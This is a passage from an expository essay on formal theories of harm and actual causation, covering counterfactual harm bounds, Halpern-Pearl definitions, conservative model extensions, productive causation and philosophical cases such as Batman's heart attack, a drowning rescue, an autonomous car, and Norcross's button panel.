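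Their objection is strongest when the doctor can't learn what a man would have chosen. If the doctor can ask the men, both approaches lead to treating only those who want the treatment, and 70% recover.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) generalise this objection in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, arguing that more people will usually die if policymakers penalise harm. Defenders of the penalty can reply that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one. If the two count equally, the decision depends only on average effects, not on hidden harm.

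Sarvet and Stensrud object that this reply depends on types of patient that nobody can observe. No patient would know how well a policy had served them, and nobody could compare two policies by direct observation. They argue that a regulator who adopted the approach would be imposing "an unverifiable metaphysics" on everyone, but say they promote neither approach.

They argue that interventionist harm, which compares average outcomes, is closer to medical practice. If trials show that two treatments work equally well on average, a doctor who prescribes either meets the standard of care, even if some patients would have done better on the other. They also consider the but-for test in malpractice cases. On one reading, a doctor is liable only if it was certain at the time that the patient would die with the treatment and live without it. When that is certain, average effects and counterfactuals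 give the same answer.

But interventionist harm also depends on the level of detail. Before anyone measures the blood marker, the treatment does no interventionist harm, because it raises average recovery from 50% to 80%. Once doctors can measure the marker, giving the treatment to patients with the marker is harmful. Sarvet and Stensrud build this dependence into their definition, which uses only features that have been measured and for which the investigator knows whether treatment helps or hurts. The definition avoids unobservable types of patient, but a better blood test can still change whether a treatment counts as harmful.

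*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) answers the charge that decisions with counterfactual utilities are incoherent by giving axioms from which a coherent theory of them follows. It also argues that statisticians should not dictate what decision-makers value. These arguments defend the weight that a doctor may give to harm, but they don't show that the unobserved outcomes exist or that data can reveal how common they are.

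Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, set the ethical dispute aside and respond to the complaint that harm is usually impossible to measure. They point out that a doctor may not need the exact figure. If harm counts w times as heavily as benefit, the rule is to treat when benefit > w × harm. Since benefit equals harm plus the average effect, this is the same as:

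harm < average effect / (w − 1)

Dawid and Senn give another example, with an average effect of 0.28, in which the data only narrow the probability of harm to between 0 and 0.12. They use it to show that the exact probability remains unknown. But if harm counts three times as heavily as benefit, the rule is to treat whenever the probability of harm is below 0.14. The whole range is below 0.14, so the decision is to treat whatever the exact probability is.

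In the blood marker example, the average effect is 0.3 and the harm is between 0.1 and 0.2. If harm counts three times as heavily as benefit, the threshold is 0.15 and the data do not determine whether to treat everyone. If it counts four times as heavily, the threshold is 0.1 and the rule is against treating everyone.

### Whether there is always a hidden variable

So far, each patient has had a definite type, such as "recovers only if treated". Pearl's method represents the type by a hidden response variable, which specifies what would happen to the patient under each option. The variable has a definite value, though we may not know it. Dawid and Senn object that such a variable makes sense only in a fully deterministic universe, and that even there we would lack the information to use it.

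Beckers agrees with the objection to determinism but not with the conclusion that we should give up counterfactuals. He argues that Pearl faces a dilemma. If response variables describe real features of patients, we can't assume that such features always exist. If they are only a mathematical device, anyone who bases a verdict on them mistakes a feature of the mathematics for a feature of the world.

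Beckers relies partly on the earlier example, in which a coarse description of a deterministic system leaves no real detail for a hidden variable to represent. The example assumes a most detailed level of description, and Beckers acknowledges that someone could deny this. He also argues that there is little scientific evidence that every domain has a deterministic causal model. According to one popular view in the philosophy of science, there is no causation in fundamental physics, so even deterministic physics would not guarantee such a model.

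Sometimes we also have good reason to ignore deterministic details that do exist. A language model samples its words using a pseudo-random number generator, which is deterministic, but people usually treat the generator as an implementation detail and the sampling as random.

Beckers's alternative, which applies only to causally complete models, has two rules:

- If a variable's direct causes would have had the same values as they actually did, the variable keeps its actual value.
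- If any of those causes would have been different, the variable takes each value with the probability that the model gives for the new causes, independently of what actually happened.

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* calls keeping the actual value "actualized refinement" and bases a definition of actual causation on it. Beckers notes that Dawid suggested the independence rule in 2000 for models that include all the relevant causes.

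Beckers also cites an example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil about Russian roulette. A player must spin and fire either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. Suppose the default is the six-chamber gun and the player picks the seven-chamber gun. The chance of dying is 1/7, and the chance of surviving with the default gun is 5/6. By the independence rule, the expected harm is 1/7 × 5/6, or about 0.12, and the expected benefit is 1/6 × 6/7, or about 0.14. The seven-chamber gun is better on average, but choosing it still carries a substantial chance of killing a player who would otherwise have lived.

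### Harm when the outcome is a matter of chance

If recovery depends only on treatment and pure chance, the independence rule gives an exact figure for harm. With recovery rates of 80% and 50%, the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, instead of a range from 0 to 0.2.

That figure is correct only if the model is complete. Suppose the blood marker also affects recovery, and everything else is chance. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for patients with the marker and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for those without it, which averages 0.14. The average effect is still 0.3, but the expected harm has risen by 40%. To know how much harm a treatment does, we therefore need to know what level of detail includes every relevant factor.

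A model of this kind can describe Treatment 1, which never harms anyone, if it includes whether the treatment worked. If the model leaves this out, the independence rule gives 0.1 for any treatment with the same recovery rates. Suppose the treatment works by pure chance in 60% of treated patients, who all recover, and that everyone else has a 50% chance of recovery. If a treated patient died, the treatment did not work. Without treatment, nothing would have worked either, so the direct cause of the outcome would have been the same. By Beckers's first rule, the patient would still have died, so the harm is 0.

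For Treatment 2, the extra variable records whether the treatment cured the patient, killed the patient or was never given. This variable would have had a different value without the treatment, so the independence rule applies and the harm is still 0.1. The difference between the two treatments therefore doesn't depend on hidden types of patient. Doctors could look for evidence of this difference by checking whether the treatment had worked in patients who died. They would still have to accept Beckers's first rule, which no experiment can test directly because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment.

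Watson and Beckers extend this approach to models with both hidden variables and chance. They prove that, without further assumptions, data on treatment and recovery give the same range for harm whether or not the models are deterministic. The limits of 0 and 0.2, and the narrower limits with the marker, therefore do not depend on determinism.

To narrow the range, Watson and Beckers consider the assumption that treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. In one of their examples, the recovery rates are again 49% and 21%, but with new records of what patients chose. The trial alone allows a harm of up to 0.21. The records lower this limit to 0.16, and adding the assumption lowers it to 0.115. A doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit can then justify treatment, because the limit is below that doctor's threshold of 0.14.

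We can apply the same inequality to a trial with recovery rates of 80% and 50%:

harm ≤ q(1 − p) / (q + 1 − p) = 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.143

The same doctor's threshold is 0.15, so the assumption justifies treating everyone. But the blood marker shows that the assumption is false, because treatment lowers the chance of recovery for patients with the marker. Without the assumption, the range is again 0.1 to 0.2, so the decision is unsettled. Watson and Beckers give a test for whether the assumption fits the available data, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the assumption is true at a finer level of detail.

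Watson and Beckers also assume that every outcome keeps some minimum chance of happening, even when we know all the hidden causes. In an experiment on education and income, with age hidden, this assumption narrowed the ranges by roughly 80%. They warn that the minimum they used there, about 12%, is optimistic. Real hidden causes are probably more detailed than age in two categories, and adding detail can only push the chances closer to 0 or 1.

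The independence rule also gives an odd result for treatments that don't change the recovery rate. Suppose 50% of patients recover with or without a pill. The expected harm then depends on whether the model has an arrow from the pill to recovery, even though no trial could distinguish the two models. With the arrow, the outcomes with and without the pill are independent, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Without the arrow, each patient's outcome would have been the same without the pill, so the harm is 0.

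Watson and Beckers suggest using the harm of an ineffective treatment as a guide to how heavily to penalise harm. They note that almost every treatment has some expected harm in probabilistic models, even if it improves everyone's chances, so a penalty chosen with deterministic models in mind will be too strict. This correction is sensible, but a doctor must still decide whether a treatment has no influence at all or merely leaves the chances unchanged.

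The most we can say about whether a treatment harmed a particular patient may be a probability. Suppose two treated patients die, one with the marker and one without, and there are no further causes to find. Without treatment, the patient with the marker would have had a 0.9 chance of recovery and the other a 0.1 chance, so these are also the amounts of counterfactual harm. Whether either patient would have lived without treatment has no yes-or-no answer, and neither better treatment records nor a larger trial would provide one.

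A court that insists on a yes-or-no answer must decide what it means for a death to depend on treatment. If it means that the patient would certainly have lived without the treatment, neither death depended on it. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* requires only that the outcome might have been different, and by that standard both deaths depended on the treatment. Under either standard, the court would treat the two patients alike, although one was nine times as likely as the other to have lived without the treatment.

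## Adding intermediate steps: preemption and the stability of causes

Suppose a modeller adds a step between an event and its outcome, such as whether a patient's heart stopped, and changes nothing else. The new step doesn't alter what would have happened without the event, so counterfactual harm stays the same unless we exclude a causal route. Actual-cause harm can change because the new variable is another fact we can hold fixed.

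### Batman's heart attack and the cannonball

Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him if he had still been alive. Let H, C and D record whether he has a heart attack, whether the cannonball hits him and whether he dies. The simplest model has one equation, D = H or C, which means that D is 1 if at least one of H and C is 1. Life has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and the default utility is 1.

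If we set H to 0 in this model, the cannonball still kills Batman, even if we hold C at its actual value of 1. The heart attack alone therefore caused no harm, and neither did the cannonball alone. But if we set both H and C to 0, Batman lives, so the two events together are a cause of his death and harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues add two variables, S for whether Batman dies of the heart attack and K for whether the cannonball kills him:

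- S = H
- K = (1 − S) × C
- D = S or K

In the actual case S = 1 and K = 0, because a cannonball cannot kill a man who is already dead. We can now hold K at 0 and set H to 0. Then S = 0 and Batman lives, so the heart attack alone caused his death and harmed him. The harm is strict because, with nothing held fixed, he would have died even without the heart attack, and that outcome is no worse than what happened.

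The cannonball no longer counts as a cause, because setting C to 0 leaves S at 1 and Batman still dies. The pair of events no longer counts either, because the heart attack passes the test without the cannonball, and AC3 requires that a cause contain no unnecessary events.

The coarse equation also fits other stories. If the cannonball had killed Batman first, the equations would be K = C and S = (1 − K) × H. If both had killed him at the same instant, they would be S = H and K = C.

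| Model | Heart attack alone did harm | Cannonball alone did harm | Only the two together did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: D = H or C | No | No | Yes |
| Heart attack kills first | Yes | No | No |
| Cannonball kills first | No | Yes | No |
| Both kill at once | No | No | Yes |

In all three detailed models, H and C affect D just as they do in the coarse one. The models differ in what killed Batman, which has to be settled with evidence. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a lawyer who wants to show that A's shot killed the victim, not B's, might point out that the bullet entered from the left, whereas B's would have entered from the right. They conclude that in any case of preemption, the model needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the actual cause.

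### Conservative extensions

Adding variables can produce any verdict if the modeller may also change how the old variables behave. In the story of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, a modeller could add a second way for Billy's throw to shatter the bottle, even when his rock misses. Billy's throw would then be a cause of the shattering, but only because the new model describes a different situation.

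To exclude such changes, Halpern defines a conservative extension in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2018). The larger model has the same background variables as the smaller one and all of its endogenous variables, possibly with others added. If we set all but one of the smaller model's endogenous variables to any values, the remaining one must have the same value in both models in every context. Halpern compares this to looking at a situation through a better magnifying glass, which may reveal new variables without changing any result we already knew.

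Adding S and K to the Batman model is a conservative extension. If we don't intervene on the new variables, the detailed equations give D = H or ((not H) and C), which is the same as H or C.

Halpern proves that a model and its conservative extension make the same predictions about the old variables after any intervention on those variables. This explains why counterfactual harm doesn't change. Its formula uses only the outcomes of the action and the default action in each context, and the contexts and their probabilities are the same in both models. If the default is no heart attack, the harm to Batman is 0 in both. Excluding the route through K gives a harm of 1, but only the detailed model has that route.

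### A verdict that alternates without end

Halpern and Hitchcock asked in 2011 whether a causal verdict could switch back and forth as a modeller adds variables. They thought that if it could, a lawyer should be able to object to an opponent who picks one model from the sequence, but that a verdict's eventually settling would be a strong reason to accept it.

Halpern later proved that the verdict can alternate forever, even if each model conservatively extends the previous one. The theorem concerns the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, which differs from the one in the harm account. The 2005 definition lets us set other variables to values they did not actually have. In the coarse Batman model, we can set C to 0, and then whether he dies depends on H. Each event is therefore a cause by itself. For the same reason, both throws count as causes in the coarse model of Suzy and Billy.

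The 2005 definition limits this freedom by also requiring that the outcome occur again once we return the supposed cause to its actual value. The outcome must occur even if we also return some of the other variables we changed to their actual values, or hold further variables at theirs.

Halpern's construction starts with two variables, A and B, that both equal 1 and do not affect each other. The table shows the first steps in the actual context, where every variable equals 1.

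| Model | New variable | B is 0 only if | Is A = 1 a cause of B = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | None | Never | No |
| M₁ | X₁, set by the context | A = 0 and X₁ = 0 | Yes |
| M₂ | Y₁ = X₁ | A = 0 and X₁ = Y₁ = 0, or A = 1 and X₁ ≠ Y₁ | No |
| M₃ | X₂, set by the context | As in M₂, or A = 0 and X₂ = 0 | Yes |

In M₁, B depends on A if we set X₁ to 0. M₁ is still a conservative extension, because X₁ stays at 1 unless we intervene on it, and while X₁ is 1, B is 1 whatever A is. In M₂, we can still make B equal 0 by setting A and X₁ to 0, since Y₁ follows X₁. But the further condition now fails, because if we return A to 1 and hold Y₁ at its actual value of 1 while X₁ is 0, the mismatch between X₁ and Y₁ makes B equal 0. M₃ adds a second variable that works as X₁ did in M₁, a later Y₂ cancels its effect, and the pattern continues.

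Halpern finds the theorem disconcerting but doubts that it matters in practice. A child may first think that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. Halpern argues that few further discoveries will change the verdict, because a feature nobody has noticed is probably irrelevant except in very abnormal circumstances.

The harm account uses a later definition, which Halpern introduced in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) as simpler than the earlier versions. This definition lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. X₁ actually equals 1, and as long as it does, changing A has no effect on B. So under this definition, A = 1 is never a cause by itself anywhere in the sequence.

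However, A still alternates between being part of a cause and not. In M₁, setting A and X₁ to 0 together makes B = 0, and neither change is enough alone, so the pair is a joint cause. In M₂, X₁ and Y₁ are each causes on their own, because setting either to 0 while holding the other at 1 creates a mismatch. AC3 then excludes A from any cause that contains X₁ or Y₁, and changing A alone has no effect. In M₃, A and X₂ form a new joint cause, but they stop being one when M₄ adds Y₂. If B = 1 were an injury, the person who did A would have jointly caused harm in every second model.

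### Harm lasts, but a finding of no harm may not

Under the modified definition, judgments of harm are much more stable for single events than for members of a group. Suppose the single event X = x harmed someone in the coarse model. Then, for some alternative x′ and some set of variables W, changing X to x′ while holding W at its actual values gives a better outcome. This claim involves only old variables, so by Halpern's lemma it is still true in any conservative extension if we use the same W and let the new variables follow their equations.

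The other conditions hold too. The actual outcome is the same, so it is still below the default. AC3 holds automatically for a single variable. H3 depends on what would have happened if only X had been changed, which is also a claim about old variables. So if a single event causes harm, or strict harm, in a coarse model, it also does so in every conservative extension with the same utilities and default.

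Adding a variable can, however, turn a finding of no harm into a finding of harm. Suppose a patient with an untreatable infection takes a vitamin pill, which has no effect, and dies. Let V = 1 if the patient takes the pill, and add a variable Z for whether the vitamin is in the patient's blood, with Z = V. Suppose also that the patient would live if V = 0 and Z = 1, and would die otherwise. Since Z follows V, this combination arises only if we intervene on Z, so the extension is conservative. But if we hold Z at its actual value of 1 and set V to 0, the patient lives, so in the extended model the pill strictly harmed the patient.

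The same trick works for almost any event. Add Z = X, and let the outcome improve only if X changes while Z keeps its actual value. There are three exceptions:

- The person is already at or above the default utility. H1 then fails, and new variables cannot change that. However many variables we add to the story of the golf clubs, Batman did Robin no harm if Robin was not entitled to any.
- The range of outcomes contains nothing better than what happened.
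- X is itself an effect of the outcome, so the new equation would create a causal loop.

The pill example is absurd because its equation is false. Halpern, who credits Hitchcock with the point, observes that a modeller who adds a variable must accept that it is possible to intervene on it. Anyone who blames the pill must therefore claim that a patient with the vitamin in their blood would survive if they had not swallowed the pill, and an experiment could refute this. So a modeller can't overturn a finding of no harm just by inventing a variable, though a true discovery could.

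An ordinary medical fact can have the same effect. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient with a fatal tumour, the wound becomes infected, and the patient dies. Let P = 1 if the surgeon operates and I = 1 if there is an infection. Suppose also that in this hospital any operation would have led to an infection, so I = P. The patient survives only if P = 1 and I = 0. In this model, the operation did no harm, because without it the patient would have died of the tumour, whether or not we hold the infection fixed.

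We now add a variable G for whether the tumour is gone, with G = P, and let survival depend on G and I instead of P and I. We can hold G at 1 and set P to 0, which gives a patient with no tumour and no infection. That patient lives, so the operation strictly harmed the real patient. Some people may accept this verdict because the operation caused the infection that killed the patient. Others will object that the comparison is with a patient whose tumour vanished without surgery. Counterfactual harm, with no operation as the default, is 0 in both models.

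The surgical example also counts against Halpern and Hitchcock's suggestion that new variables change the causes only if they alter the "topology" of the model. In the Batman case, S and K create a new path from the heart attack through S and K to death. In the surgical case, there are two paths from the operation to the outcome both before and after G is added, and G lies on one of them. Yet adding G makes the operation a cause under both the 2005 and the modified definitions.

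Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, discuss another example, due to Brad Weslake. A lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it is on if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are at −1. Since B and C match, moving A can't turn the lamp off.

Equivalently, the lamp is on if at least one position is unused. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for each position that records whether it is unused. Position 0 is unused, and the other two are in use. If we hold fixed that position 1 is in use and move A to 0, no position is unused, and the lamp goes off. A's setting is now a cause of the light. Halpern shows that a modeller can instead add a variable for each position that records whether at least two switches are in it. With those variables, A's setting is not a cause. If the light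 kept a patient awake, whoever set switch A would have harmed the patient in the first refined model but not in the second.

Gössler and colleagues object that the verdict should not depend on which of two logically equivalent descriptions we use. Halpern replies to such examples that the descriptions differ in what they imply about interventions. In the first description, for instance, someone could hold the "position 1 is in use" mechanism steady while moving the switch. This is a good reply if the lamp's wiring contains such a part. But Halpern also allows variables that have no physical counterpart and only help to organise the story. For those, it is hard to see what evidence could show which description to use.

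Gössler and colleagues call a theory of causation correct if every cause in an abstract model remains a cause after refinement, and complete if every cause in the refined model was already a cause in the abstract one. For single events and conservative extensions, the modified definition is correct but not complete. A safety engineer could therefore rely on a cause found in a small model, but could not use that model to clear a component of blame.

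The verdict on a single event can therefore change at most once, from no harm to harm, along any sequence of conservative extensions, so it eventually stops changing. But this stability is a weaker reason to trust the final verdict than Halpern and Hitchcock hoped, because a sequence that includes a variable like Z also reaches a stable verdict, which is that the pill did harm.

When several events together harmed someone, a conservative extension can't remove the harm entirely. Changing all of the events still gives the better outcome in the larger model, so the whole group or some smaller part of it is still a cause. But individual events can stop being part of the cause. In the coarse model, for example, the heart attack and the cannonball harmed Batman together, and adding detail can rule out either one as a cause. A person who shares in a joint harm therefore has reason to ask for a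 finer model, but a conservative extension won't help a person who did harm alone.

### Counting only normal alternatives

To stop verdicts from alternating, Halpern proposes ignoring far-fetched alternatives. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the idea with someone who leaves work at 5:30 as usual, meets unusually bad traffic and gets home ten minutes late. We blame the traffic, not the departure time, although leaving at 5:20 would also have prevented the delay.

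To make this precise, Halpern ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. A world gives a value to every endogenous variable, and a witness counts only if the world it produces is at least as normal as the actual one. Halpern also assumes that new variables normally obey their equations, so any world in which a new variable departs from its equation fails this test. The extension must also preserve the old comparisons of normality with the actual world.

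Under these assumptions, Halpern proves that if a single event is not a cause in one model, it is not a cause in any conservative extension of that model. A pair of events can become a joint cause as the model is extended and later stop being one, but once it has stopped, it can't become one again, so no verdict can alternate forever.

Halpern proves this for the 2005 definition, but the argument for single events also works for the modified definition. Suppose an event is a cause in the larger model, and the witness holds some new variables at their actual values. If the equations would give those same values in the witness world, holding them fixed makes no difference, and the event is also a cause in the smaller model. If the equation for any of these variables would give a different value, the witness world is too abnormal to count.

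This blocks the vitamin pill, but it also blocks two verdicts that many people would want to keep or at least consider.

| Event | Witness world | Equation that fails there |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin pill | No pill, but the vitamin is in the blood | Z = V |
| Operation | No operation, but the tumour is gone | G = P |
| Heart attack | No heart attack, and the cannonball hits but does not kill | K = (1 − S) × C |

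In the last case, Batman is alive when the cannonball hits him, so the equation for K gives 1, but the witness holds K at 0. No other witness is available, because Batman survives only if both S and K are 0, and while C keeps its actual value of 1, K can be 0 only by departing from its equation. The heart attack therefore did no harm by itself, and we return to the coarse model's verdict that the two events harmed him together.

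The remedy doesn't have this drawback under the definition Halpern designed it for. Under that definition we can set C to 0, so in the witness world Batman has no heart attack and no cannonball hits him. All the equations for S and K hold in that world, and nothing about it is strange. The modified definition rules this witness out because the cannonball did hit him. It yields the usual verdict on Batman only if an equation is broken, which Halpern's assumption forbids.

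A modeller could drop the assumption and judge how strange each world is individually. A world in which a cannonball hits a healthy Batman without killing him might be no stranger than the actual one, while a world in which someone has vitamins in their blood without ever having taken any might be stranger. These rankings would give the desired verdicts, but the modeller would have to justify them separately, and the theorem would no longer guarantee stability.

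Halpern accepts that the assumption is strong. Halpern and Hitchcock warn that adding normality makes a model harder to justify, because "normal" can refer to morality, social convention, what is typical or statistically frequent. A harm account already needs a default utility, so adding normality would give people two sets of norms to argue about.

### Preemption and switching

The modified definition has another problem that adding detail does not fix. Suppose a hospital has two contaminated drip lines. A patient must have one of them, a nurse chooses line 1, and the infection kills the patient. Let L = 1 if the nurse chooses line 1 and 0 if line 2, and let F₁ and F₂ record whether fluid flows through each line. Then F₁ = L, F₂ = 1 − L, and the patient dies if fluid flows through either line.

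Line 2 was not in use, so we can hold F₂ at 0. If we then set L to 0, no fluid flows through either line and the patient lives. The nurse's choice of line 1 therefore strictly harmed the patient, although it only determined which line carried the contaminated fluid.

In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) call this kind of event a switch. In their example, a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and a light flashes either way. They argue that the switch is not a cause of the flash, while Suzy's throw is a cause of the broken bottle, and that no earlier definition they examine gets both cases right. Both events are causes under the Halpern-Pearl definitions, and neither is a cause under an earlier definition by Beckers and Vennekens. According to Lee and Bareinboim, the definition in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* also wrongly classifies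 the switch as a cause.

In a coarse enough model, the two cases differ only in the names of their variables. If we take the cannonball as given, Batman dies either from a heart attack or, without one, from the cannonball, so the equation is D = H or (not H). If we leave out the flow through the drip lines, the patient dies either from line 1 or, without it, from line 2, so the equation is D = L or (not L). Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat the two cases alike, so if it clears the nurse, it must also clear the heart attack.

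Lee and Bareinboim conclude that the difference between preemption and switching has to come from the model. The modeller can add intermediate variables, as in the detailed Batman model, or divide the outcome according to how it came about. But the definition of causation must also use the added detail to distinguish the two cases, and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition does not. Under that definition, there is no cause in either coarse model and a cause in both detailed ones.

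Their own definition, productive actual causation, has three conditions for X = x to be a cause of an outcome:

- **Dependence.** Changing X, perhaps along with some other variables, changes the outcome, and none of these changes is unnecessary. The other variables can take any values, but they must be variables that changing X would not affect.
- **Production.** There is a path from X to the outcome on which every intermediate variable changes too and is itself a cause of the outcome.
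- **Asymmetry.** If X had taken the alternative value, that value would not have met the first two conditions.

The nurse's choice fails the first condition. F₁ and F₂ both change when L changes, so we can't hold either fixed, and the patient dies whichever line the nurse chooses. Batman's heart attack meets both conditions. The cannonball doesn't depend on the heart attack, so we can set C to 0, and Batman then lives if he has no heart attack. The heart attack's path to death runs through S, which also changes and is itself a cause. The cannonball fails the second condition because its only path runs through K, which is 0 with or without the cannonball.

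If we used this test for the causal part of H2, it would also rule out harm from the vitamin pill, because the level of vitamin in the blood depends on the pill and so can't be held fixed. It would rule out harm from the operation for the same reason. Productive causation therefore distinguishes Batman's heart attack from the pill, which Halpern's assumption about normality could not do.

But it no longer guarantees that a single event that causes harm in one model still does so in a more detailed one. Lee and Bareinboim count each of two independent fires as a cause when either would have burned the building down. The equation in the coarse Batman model, D = H or C, has the same form, so the cannonball is a cause there, but it stops being one when we add S and K. Adding variables can also turn an event that was not a cause into one. In Halpern's model M₁, X₁ does not depend on A, so we can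 set X₁ to 0, and A becomes a productive cause of B although it was not one in M₀.

The definition's result also depends on whether the model has a variable for a backup's readiness to act. Suppose one gunman shoots a victim while a second waits to shoot if the first does not. Lee and Bareinboim note that a backup who withdraws on seeing the first cause has the structure of a switch. Without a variable for readiness, we can't hold the second gunman's shot fixed, because it depends on the first gunman's, so the first gunman does not count as a cause of the death. If the model also has a variable for whether the second gunman was willing to shoot, we can set it to "unwilling", because the first shot doesn't affect it. The victim then lives if the first gunman does not shoot, so the first gunman counts as a cause.

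## Splitting actions and outcomes into finer ones

A modeller can also add detail by changing the values that existing variables can take. For example, an action may gain a new option, or one outcome may become several.

### A gentler rescue

Betty is drowning in a fast river. Veronica pulls her out by the arm, breaking it. Shiffrin, the philosopher who devised the case, holds that Veronica harmed Betty, because Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking it. Beckers and colleagues show that this judgment depends on whether the model includes that possibility.

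Let P stand for what Veronica does. Suppose P has only two values, 0 for leaving Betty in the river and 1 for the rescue that breaks her arm, and the outcome O records only whether Betty drowns or survives. The only alternative to the rescue is then worse for Betty, so H2 fails and Veronica did no harm, whatever the default utility is.

Now add P = 2 for a rescue that leaves the arm intact, and let O distinguish survival with a broken arm from survival unhurt. Suppose drowning has a utility of 0, a broken arm 0.8, and survival unhurt 1. If the default utility is 1, all three conditions hold:

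- **H1.** Betty's utility of 0.8 is below the default.
- **H2.** Setting P to 2 would have given her a utility of 1.
- **H3.** Nothing had to be held fixed to get that result, so the alternative really would have been better.

Veronica therefore strictly harmed Betty. But if the default is the utility of drowning, H1 requires 0.8 < 0, which is false, so there is no harm. Beckers and colleagues find this default quite defensible, since Betty would presumably have cared only about getting out alive. With these numbers, there is strict harm if and only if the default is above 0.8.

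Under counterfactual harm, adding the gentle rescue to the model makes no difference unless the modeller chooses it as the default action. If the default is to leave Betty in the river, the harm is 0 and the benefit is 0.8. If the default is the gentle rescue, the harm is 0.2.

If the default utility stays the same and a new option doesn't change what the old ones would have led to, adding that option can create actual-cause harm but can't remove it. H2 requires only one alternative that leads to something better, and every alternative in the smaller model is still in the larger one. The same is true of strict harm under the same assumptions. A shorter list of options therefore favors the person accused of harm.

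Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people may disagree about whether the gentle rescue belongs on the list. They quote the philosopher Klocksiem, who remarks that it seems possible to save someone from drowning without breaking an arm. That is true in general, but it doesn't show that Veronica could have done it in this river.

### Alerting the driver

The dispute about the autonomous car has the same form. Under the manufacturer's standard, a driver has 10 seconds to take control after an alert, but the car would have hit the stationary vehicle within 8 seconds. The manufacturer therefore gave the car two options in such cases: steering into the fence (F = 1) or doing nothing (F = 0).

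Let C be 1 if there is a stationary car ahead, and let FH and CH record whether Bob's car hits the fence and whether it hits the other car. The equations are:

- F = C
- FH = F
- CH = C × (1 − FH)

Bob's utility is 0.5 if his car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the other car and 1 if it hits neither. The default utility is 1. The car steers into the fence (F = 1), hits it (FH = 1) and misses the other car (CH = 0), so Bob's utility is 0.5 and H1 holds. For H2, we hold CH at 0 and set F to 0. The car then hits nothing and Bob is unhurt, so steering into the fence harmed him. The harm is not strict, however, because H3 fails. If we hold nothing fixed, setting F to 0 makes the car hit the other car, which is worse for Bob than hitting the fence.

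In Bob's model, the car has a third option, F = 2, which is to alert him. If he is right about his driving, the car would then have hit nothing and his utility would have been 1. H2 and H3 both hold for this alternative, so the car strictly harmed him.

The manufacturer could accept the third option and still deny strict harm. If Bob would have needed the full 10 seconds, an alert would have led to the same crash as doing nothing, and H3 would fail for both alternatives.

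| Options in the model | Is CH in the model? | Harm | Strict harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence or nothing | No | No | No |
| Fence or nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fence, nothing or alert, if Bob would have escaped | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fence, nothing or alert, if Bob would have crashed | Yes | Yes | No |

Once both sides include the alert, they disagree only about what it would have led to. Tests in a driving simulator could provide evidence on that question, which does not arise in the two-option model.

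### Harm relative to an alternative

The rough rescue left Betty 0.8 better off than drowning and 0.2 worse off than a gentle rescue would have. Both comparisons remain true however many other options a modeller adds. Adding options can therefore change a verdict of harm only when the claim doesn't specify which alternative the act is compared with.

This is a reason to name the contrast, as in Bontly's definition. The philosopher Alastair Norcross goes further and holds that the fundamental moral facts about harm are all comparisons. On his view, an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and which alternative is appropriate depends partly on the conversation.

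*Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) recounts an example from Norcross, in which his father writes a will that leaves him half the estate. Without a will, Norcross would have inherited everything, but he has been a neglectful son and deserves nothing. People discussing his plans to invest the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him, while people discussing his neglect can truly say that the will benefited him. In the terms of Richens and colleagues, the default action depends on the conversation. If utility is Norcross's share of the estate, the harm is 0.5 when the default is to write no will, and the benefit is 0.5 when the default is to disinherit him.

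Eggleston objects that on this view a person could correctly say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and that was true, but the act was not a harming." Eggleston also points out that tort law, among other things, needs a definite answer about whether an act harmed someone, and proposes comparing every act with what would have happened if the agent had been inactive or absent.

With a fixed comparison of this kind, adding new options doesn't change the verdict. Veronica benefited Betty, however many gentler rescues we add. But the same comparison has an awkward result in another of Norcross's cases. An agent sits at a panel of 100 buttons, numbered 0 to 99, that control how much a victim suffers. Button 0 causes no suffering, each higher number causes slightly more, and pressing nothing causes the most. The agent presses 99. Suppose the victim's utility falls in equal steps from 1 for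 button 0 to 0 for no button. Pressing 99 then gives the victim a benefit of 0.01 compared with inactivity, but a harm of 0.99 compared with pressing button 0, which was just as easy.

Eggleston accepts that the agent benefited the victim but says this earns the agent little moral credit. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that facts about harm would then be irrelevant to how anyone should think about the choice. He also adds a bystander who would have pressed 0 if the agent had not been there. The agent still benefited the victim compared with staying and doing nothing, but harmed the victim compared with never having been there. "The agent presses nothing" therefore covers two finer alternatives with opposite results, so the judgment of harm can depend on the level of detail even when the comparison is fixed.

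Norcross addresses the odd remark about yesterday's conversation by comparing "harm" to "here", whose reference depends on where the speaker is, and to "polite", whose standards depend on whose customs people are discussing. He also expects such shifts to be rare. If he poked Eggleston in the eye with a sharp stick, people could truly call it harm in almost any conversation. This answer works well for clear cases like that one, but it helps less with Betty and Bob, where people who know the whole story still disagree about which alternatives to consider.

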